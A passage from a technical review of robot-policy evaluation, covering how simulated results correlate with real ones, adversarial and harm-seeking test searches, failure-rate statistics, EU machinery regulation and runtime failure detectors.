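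*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of simulated and real results under changed conditions. It covers five VLAs, nine tasks and three simulators, with 1,115 real rollouts. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Instruction | New objects |
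|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

None of the three is reliable for visual changes, which are the subject of most robustness tests. But the numbers are rough, because each combination of policy, task and change had only five real rollouts, and a random ordering of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The "Vision" column also combines blur and contrast with changes of light, so it doesn't isolate physical changes.

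In the study's real-robot tests, new objects did the most harm and visual changes the least. REALM reproduced this order. VLA-Arena made layout changes look worst, and SIMPLER made visual changes look more harmful than reworded instructions, when the reverse was true. An engineer who relied on SIMPLER might therefore have spent the budget on lighting data when other data was needed more. Training the policies briefly on REALM data before testing them there raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. More training isn't necessarily better, because a policy can memorise the simulated movements and look more robust than it is.

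*REALM* (2025) itself reported closer agreement, with consistently high correlations between real and simulated results across nearly 800 pairs of rollouts, three VLAs and five kinds of change. It measured progress through the task instead of success. Progress scores give partial credit, which may account for some of the difference. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), using an earlier simulator, reports that simulated results explained about half of the variation in real ones (R² from 0.46 to 0.52) for changes that included table texture and camera position.

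### Testing inside a video model

A learned video model can replace the simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, uses the video generator Veo 2, fine-tuned on robot recordings. The model takes the current camera images and the policy's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy acts on those, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Unlike RoboART, this method lets errors build up.

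To test a change, the team edited the overhead camera's image at the start of an attempt, and a second model generated matching views for the other three cameras. They then recreated the same scenes for a real two-armed robot. They ran more than 1,600 real attempts with eight versions of a policy and tested five of those versions under changed conditions.

For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that added soft toys would reduce success the least, a coloured cloth would reduce it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce it the most. Predicted and real success correlated at 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. This is promising, but the correlation is based on only four kinds of change, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate that strongly about 7% of the time. The model also predicted lower success rates than the real ones in both nominal and changed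 conditions. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for estimating a failure rate.

In the real-robot tests of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), added objects hurt the policies' performance the most of all the changes, and lighting hurt it the least. This ranking may not hold for other robots.

The Gemini Robotics Team also searched for unsafe behaviour and reproduced what they found with real props. Told to close a laptop, for instance, the robot closed it on a pair of scissors. Such examples show that a predicted failure can also happen on a physical robot, though the team doesn't say how many predicted failures did not. They didn't test changes of light or camera position. The video model has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes generates an object out of nowhere while the gripper is handling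 another, so a tester should watch the video of a predicted failure before rebuilding it on hardware.

### Scenes rebuilt from a photograph

RoboSnap, the system of Zhang, Yi and colleagues, builds a simulated copy of a table from a single photograph. It reconstructs the objects within the robot's reach as solid shapes and adjusts their positions until they rest on one another without floating or overlapping. It uses Gaussian splatting to represent the rest of the room as a backdrop of many small coloured blobs, which can be rendered from new angles but not touched. The system guesses the objects' mass and friction from their appearance, so it is a weak basis for testing changes in contact.

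Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on real demonstrations of ten tasks, then ran it on the real robot, with 30 attempts per task, and in the reconstructed scenes. Real and simulated success rates across the tasks had a correlation of 0.887 for π0.5 and 0.849 for π0. The policies had no simulated training data, so these correlations are good evidence that the reconstructed scenes resemble the real ones in the ways that affect the policy's behavior. But all of these results come from nominal conditions.

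The team also changed the real scenes in six ways and ran 30 attempts per task for each change. The table gives the average success of π0.5 models, including one whose training data was 40% simulated.

| Real condition | Real demonstrations only | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Extra objects | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Room light off | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Tablecloth | 25.7% | 35.0% |
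| Object moved 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Different arm start | 5.7% | 23.3% |

The simulated data included all six kinds of change and reduced the average loss from 13.3 to 8.5 points, so reconstructed scenes can supply useful training data. The results don't show whether these scenes also predict failures, because the team reports no simulated success rates under the six changes. RoboSnap can already produce such changes for training, so testing this would need no further robot time. The team could take the policy trained only on real demonstrations, run it in the altered simulated scenes, and compare its losses with those in the middle column of the table.

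## What failure rates say about readiness for deployment

A failure rate found by searching for bad configurations is evidence that they exist within the limits the tester chose. Even a rate confirmed by hardware tests doesn't predict how often the robot will fail in daily use, because the search doesn't measure how often those configurations occur. To decide whether to use the robot, its owner needs to know that frequency and what happens when an attempt fails, since the failure rate counts a mug left on the counter the same as a mug dropped on someone's foot.

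### Weighting failures by frequency

Suppose the café robot fails in 4% of attempts under nominal conditions, 35% under random variation and 86% in the configurations that a search found. These rates and the frequencies for the two cafés in the table are invented.

| Conditions | Failure rate | Café A: share of attempts | Café A: failures per 100 attempts | Café B: share of attempts | Café B: failures per 100 attempts |
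|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 4% | 95% | 3.80 | 90% | 3.60 |
| Random variation | 35% | 4.9% | 1.72 | 5% | 1.75 |
| Searched | 86% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 5% | 4.30 |
| All | – | 100% | 5.6 | 100% | 9.65 |

With the same policy and the same search, the overall failure rate is about 5.6% in café A and 9.7% in café B. Fixing the weakness the search found would hardly reduce failures in café A, but it could remove almost half of those in café B.

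The exact lamp position that a search returns will almost never recur. To estimate how often the lighting will cause failures, the tester has to simulate nearby positions and see how far the failures extend, then check the robot's camera logs for how often the room's lighting falls within that range.

A random baseline also needs weighting if the tester sampled configurations evenly but they don't occur equally often in the room. Suppose the tester drew light levels evenly between 50 and 500 lux, and the policy failed in 60% of attempts below 140 lux and 5% above. A fifth of the range lies below 140 lux, so the baseline failure rate is 16%. If the café is below 140 lux for only 2% of its opening hours, the expected failure rate is 6.1% (0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5%).

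Even a correct average failure rate doesn't show when the failures happen. A robot that fails 5.6% of the time might fail occasionally throughout the day, or it might work well until the sun is low and then be useless for an hour. In the second case, the owner can switch it off for that hour.

### When the average is the wrong figure

The average failure rate doesn't apply to deliberate interference. If a saboteur brings a coloured lamp to café A, the robot there fails 86% of the time. The relevant figures are then the failure rate found by search and an estimate of how many people could and would set up the lamp.

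The average failure rate is also a poor guide when a single failure can injure someone. Suppose café A's robot makes 200 attempts a day, or 73,000 a year. About 73 of those are in the searched configurations, and about 63 of the 73 fail. If one in 50 of these failures hurts somebody, the café can expect more than one injury a year from configurations that add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its failure rate. To estimate injuries per year, the owner needs to count harmful failures separately.

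### What a clean result proves

The opposite mistake is to treat a test without failures as proof of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) worked out how strongly such results support safety claims about language models, and most of the arithmetic also applies to robots.

A policy that fails in 1% of independent attempts has a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹). Zero failures in 300 attempts therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%. Ruling out lower rates to the same standard quickly becomes impractical on a real robot:

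| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 62 days without a break |

These numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent. If a tester runs ten attempts in each of 30 configurations, and the configuration largely decides the outcome, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 would. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Running one attempt in each of 300 configurations gives a better estimate of the overall rate.

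This limit on the failure rate also holds only for the conditions sampled. Kaur points out that a test with no failures sets no limit for a different mix of conditions, unless something links the two sets of conditions. For example, a policy that completes three hundred attempts without failure on overcast mornings could still fail often in low afternoon sun.

A worst-case search needs a different calculation, because each configuration it tries depends on the earlier results. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. What a clean campaign proves then depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the search finds a failure if the policy is unacceptable, and q₀ the chance that it finds one if the policy is acceptable. After n independent campaigns without a failure, the odds that the policy is unacceptable are multiplied by

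[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

When q₁ = 0.9, one clean campaign divides those odds by nine if q₀ = 0.1, but by only 1.5 if q₀ = 0.85. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the result does not change the odds.

A search that finds no failures may simply be weak, so its report has to give the search's range, its budget and how reliably it finds known failures. The tester can measure that reliability by planting a failure. For example, the tester can add a few lines of code that make a working policy miss whenever the lamp's angle is between 12 and 15 degrees, then count how many of ten fresh searches find the failure.

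The same formula explains why a high failure rate found by search is a poor basis for choosing between policies. If a search can make nearly every policy fail, good or bad, then a failure is weak evidence of a policy's quality. For example, the optimised spotlights of Watanabe and colleagues made SmolVLA fail completely and OpenVLA almost completely. Failures found this way are still real, and engineers can still fix them.

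A single failure can also be weak evidence against a policy. Suppose a policy's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 attempts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and a run with one failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five failures. A rule that rejects a policy after any failed attempt will often reject good ones. If the failures are injuries, the harm may still justify such a rule.

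The argument also applies to robots, though testing them is slower. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most anyone could run on a language model, but that many would take about seven months of nonstop testing on a real robot. Simulation makes that many trials possible, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies to the simulator, not to the real robot. A robot's operating conditions are easier to measure, though, than what people will type into a chatbot.

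### Searching for harm

Most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections would give a timeout and a collision the same score, and LIBERO's scoring does not account for any damage the robot does while completing a task.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for harmful outcomes. It adds one object, such as a knife, a wine bottle or a book, to an ordinary LIBERO scene and keeps the instruction and the original objects. The method first records where the arm normally travels, where the gripper closes and where the arm repeatedly moves up and down. It then puts the new object in one of those places and runs the policy. If nothing harmful happens, it moves the object one centimetre towards the nearest point on the arm's path, or towards the place where the gripper closed, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The test is black-box because it uses only the policy's movements.

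The 135 scenarios cover three kinds of harm. Some harms result from a single event, such as knocking over a bottle or picking up a knife. Others build up over repeated events, such as knocks against a bowl. The rest require events in a certain order, such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it.

The search produced the intended harm in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, with four other policies in between. Because the search stops as soon as the harm occurs, these figures give the chance of seeing it at least once in up to ten rounds. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran the scenes found for π0.5, 59.3% of individual attempts were harmful, compared with 57.0% in the original scenes before any search. Most of the danger for this policy therefore came from placing the object in the arm's way rather than from the search.

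The results also show that a policy can fail most of its tasks while rarely doing anything unsafe. π0 did something unsafe in 0.5% of attempts in the ordinary scenes and in 93.2% with the added object. Covering parts of the image with black rectangles instead cut its success rate in the ordinary scenes from 94.2% to 31.1%, but only 3.8% of attempts were unsafe.

A policy can complete its task and still cause harm. With the added object, π0.5 completed its task in 62.1% of trials and caused the harm in 95.5%, so it did both in at least 57.6%. An ordinary benchmark would have counted those trials as successes. Better policies were also more dangerous in these scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of ordinary tasks and caused harm in 90.5% of trials, compared with 76.5% and 64.9% for OpenVLA. A likely reason is that a competent policy reliably reaches the place where the knife lies and can finish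 the steps that lead to a fire.

On a real Franka arm, π0 and π0.5 completed three pick-and-place tasks more than 90% of the time under normal conditions. With a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, they grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

These percentages suggest that the policies don't notice hazards, but they aren't accident rates, because the researchers put each hazard where the arm was bound to meet it. The instruction didn't tell the robot to avoid the knife, and the demonstrations had probably never shown one lying on the target. The method also tests only for the harms on its list, so the owner of the café robot would have to add hot drinks and customers' hands.

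### Turning failure boundaries into a gate

Some developers want a single pass-or-fail decision. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes one for industrial pick-and-place robots, based on 68 simulated scenarios. Twenty are nominal, 15 are edge cases such as small or transparent objects, ten are adversarial and 23 vary the light, colours, positions and camera at random. A policy has to meet all five requirements:

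| Requirement | What it allows in 68 attempts |
|---|---|
| Success rate of at least 92% | 5 failures |
| No collisions | none |
| Drop rate of at most 3% | 2 drops |
| Missed grasps at most 1.2 times the baseline's rate | none, if the baseline never misses |
| Average time at most 1.1 times the baseline's | – |

Counting collisions and drops separately is a clear improvement on reporting only a success rate. But 68 attempts are too few for these thresholds. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would meet the first requirement 31% of the time, and one with a rate of 95% would fail it 12% of the time. A policy that collides in 1% of attempts has about a 50% chance of completing all 68 without a collision. The fourth requirement can also override the first, because the scripted baseline controller completed all 68 scenarios, and a policy measured against it would fail after a single missed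 grasp. Kim says the thresholds are derived from industrial safety standards but doesn't show how.

Whether a policy passes also depends on which scenarios are tested. A scripted controller on the same type of arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 attempts when object weight, friction and other parameters were sampled uniformly from a wide range. A factory should therefore take the scenarios for its deployment test from its own operating conditions.

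All seven VLAs that Kim tested scored 0%, even in the nominal scenarios. One of them, GR00T N1.6, had reached 97.65% on the LIBERO Spatial suite after training on that suite's data. The gate correctly rejected these policies, but any threshold would have done so, and the result hardly tests whether this threshold separates good policies from bad. The result also isn't evidence of fragility under small changes, because the scenarios ran in a different simulator with different objects and rendering. The paper describes a set-up with one screen-capture camera, while GR00T had trained with two.

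The release gate's score, from 0 to 100, can mislead because it rewards avoiding collisions and finishing quickly even when the robot completes no tasks. The trained GR00T scored 49 this way, but a policy that closes the gripper on air and stops should not get nearly half the points. The published formula also limits a policy without successes to 45, so the score of 49 may contain an error.

Kim also maps where the scripted controller starts to fail. The first 10,000 attempts on the Franka arm cover the whole range, and another 10,000 concentrate where success was between 30% and 70%. A statistical fit then gives the friction coefficient at which half the attempts succeed, for an object of mass m in kilograms:

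μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This is 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. When the number of attempts is limited, it makes sense to concentrate them near the boundary, because conditions in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails give little information about where the boundary is.

An operating limit should be based on the success rate the owner needs. The paper instead recommends running the robot only where friction is above 0.49, the boundary at which roughly half the attempts fail, while the gate requires 92% success. By the same fit, 92% success would take a friction coefficient of about 1.1 for the 100-gram object, close to the top of the tested range, and about 1.9 for the one-kilogram object, far outside it.

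### What standards and the law require

Kim found that ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and its companion ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work beside people, contain limited guidance on validating learned policies. This finding refers to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, so a manufacturer has to check what the 2025 edition requires.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has already amended the Machinery Regulation. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally going to apply directly to machines. The European Commission must now write those duties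 into the Machinery Regulation instead, and they must apply from 2 August 2028.

Those duties will cover only robots that meet two conditions. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains them for Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies. First, the AI must be a safety component, meaning that it serves to prevent harm or that its failure could endanger people or property. AI used only for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't count as a safety function. Second, the regulation must require an outside body to assess that type of machine, though for some types a manufacturer can avoid this by following harmonised standards.

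A policy might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if it moves mugs while a separate system stops the arm near people. But if the manufacturer relies on the policy to keep the arm away from people, the policy performs a safety function. The UK government expects few machines to meet both conditions at present.

The law is less clear about a policy that stops learning once it leaves the factory. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the machines that always need outside assessment include safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't explicitly define this term in technical terms. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues for a broad reading, under which even a model with fixed parameters may qualify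 if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Most VLAs would fit that description. But Intertek's reading isn't legally binding, and the company may benefit from a broad one because it sells assessments.

People also disagree about the period until 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that makers of AI safety components will have no equivalent AI-specific duties until then. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

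The Department for the Economy lists duties including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include a worst-case search, a random baseline or a maximum failure rate. A manufacturer could use these tests as evidence for its risk assessment, but it has to choose the tests and justify the limits itself.

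### Detecting failures while the robot works

A fragile policy would be easier to accept if the robot could tell that an attempt was going wrong and stop. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect failing attempts from the numbers inside the policy. It learns from whole attempts labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when each failure began. Training pushes the highest risk score in each failed attempt above the highest score in successful ones, which teaches the network to pick out the moments that signal failure. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the detector on other successful attempts and choosing a level that only a given share of them would cross.

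The failure detector's reported balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag. On a real arm running π0.5, balanced accuracy was 91.4% and 97.2% in two sets of tasks that the detector hadn't seen in training. In simulation, it ranged from 71.3% to 89.2% on unseen tasks. The detector takes about a millisecond per step. A vision-language model that watched the video took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

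These figures come with many false alarms, because the researchers allowed them in 15 to 25% of successful attempts. Suppose a policy fails in 4% of attempts, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly stops 15% of the successes. In 1,000 attempts it catches 36 of 40 failures and raises 144 false alarms, so four out of five stops are unnecessary. That may be acceptable in a warehouse where someone is at hand to restart the robot, but probably not in a café at lunchtime.

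A more serious problem is that the threshold is reliable only if attempts during deployment resemble those used to set it, and moving a lamp or camera can make them differ. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot with clutter, new objects, different light and changed starting positions. It compared SAFE, an earlier detector that also reads the policy's internal numbers, with a version trained and calibrated on deliberately changed scenes and instructions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

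| Detector | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, normal conditions only | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, with changed conditions | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Including changed conditions improved the detector for both policies. But for π0, the improved detector still scored worse than an alarm that always sounds, and for π0-fast it scored only slightly better. These scores are averages over a wide range of alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. Still, a detector's accuracy in normal conditions doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in the conditions that make the policy fail, so the tester should also run it in the searched configurations.

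Zhang and colleagues trained a detector for harm on the results of their own search. On tasks from its training, it reduced the share of harmful attempts from 90.9% to 31.4% and lowered ordinary success by about 4 points. On new tasks, it lowered ordinary success by 10 points and reduced the share of harmful attempts from 98.3% to 46.7%, which is still nearly half.

### The case against release and the case for limited use

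People who consider today's policies unready can point to failures under mild changes. Dimming the room somewhat while the camera's exposure is locked, or turning the camera by 13 degrees, can make a working policy fail. Staff might not notice either change, so telling them to use the robot only in suitable conditions offers little protection. Random variation alone often causes most of the drop in performance, so failures aren't confined to rare configurations that only an optimiser would find. Training on one kind of change also does little to protect a policy against the others.

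One argument for limited use is that an owner controls much of the robot's surroundings. A factory can bolt the camera down, shut out daylight, fix the lamps in place and check each morning that a reference image still matches. If café B's robot stopped whenever conditions weren't nominal, it would leave 10% of the work undone, but failures would fall from 9.7 to 3.6 per 100 requested attempts. A separate safety system can also limit the arm's speed and force, or stop it when someone comes near, whatever the policy does, so that a failed attempt only wastes time and perhaps breaks a mug.

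This argument holds where the owner can enforce the limits and the separate system covers the harms that matter. A force limit would stop an arm that presses too hard on the table, but it would not prevent some of the harms in *RedVLA*, which involve ordinary movements such as carrying a knife to the plate or closing a microwave with a fork inside. Preventing those requires keeping knives and forks out of the robot's reach or using a system that recognises them.

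A failure rate alone doesn't show whether a policy is ready for deployment, because readiness also depends on where the robot will work. A policy may fail nearly 100% of the time under coloured spotlights that a search has chosen to make it fail. It can still be usable in a closed cell that handles plastic parts under fixed lamps, because nobody can bring a coloured spotlight in. The same policy isn't ready for a café counter, where customers move things, the light changes and people's hands come within the robot's reach.

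### What a test report must contain

Whoever approves or rejects a release needs enough detail to redo the reasoning. The entries on the right are invented examples for the café robot.

| The report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact system | policy version, both cameras, locked exposure, new image every half second |
| The operating conditions and how the tester measured them | 300–700 lux and camera within 3 degrees, from four weeks of logs |
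| Failures in nominal conditions | 12 in 300 attempts |
| Failures under random variation | 41 in 300 attempts, each in a new configuration drawn from the logs |
| The search | parameters and ranges, 800 configurations, 8 of 10 planted failures found |
| The worst configuration, measured again with new attempts | 33 failures in 40 |
| Whether the task was feasible there | a person using only the camera images succeeded in 10 of 10 |
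| How often such conditions occur, or who could create them | about 1 attempt in 1,000; any customer with a lamp |
| Harmful events, counted separately from failures | 2 drops and no contact with people in 600 attempts |
| Safety systems and detectors, tested in changed conditions | force limit held in 50 of 50 tests; detector caught 30 of 41 failures |
| What ran on hardware and what ran in simulation | search in simulation, everything else on the robot |

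Each count needs a confidence interval and a definition of one independent trial. The report should also list the attempts the tester excluded and explain why.

Testers must write down the limits for passing before the test starts, and the limits should reflect how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives a way to calculate them. Suppose that releasing an unsafe policy would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the policy seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The test then has to shift the odds toward the policy being safe by a factor of 100. This takes 915 attempts without harm if the test must distinguish a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, and 9,204 if it must distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%. If the budget doesn't allow that many, the case for release has to rest on the separate safety systems, and the report should say so.

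Finally, the report should name the changes that can invalidate its results, such as a new policy version, a replacement camera, a different exposure setting or new lamps over the counter.
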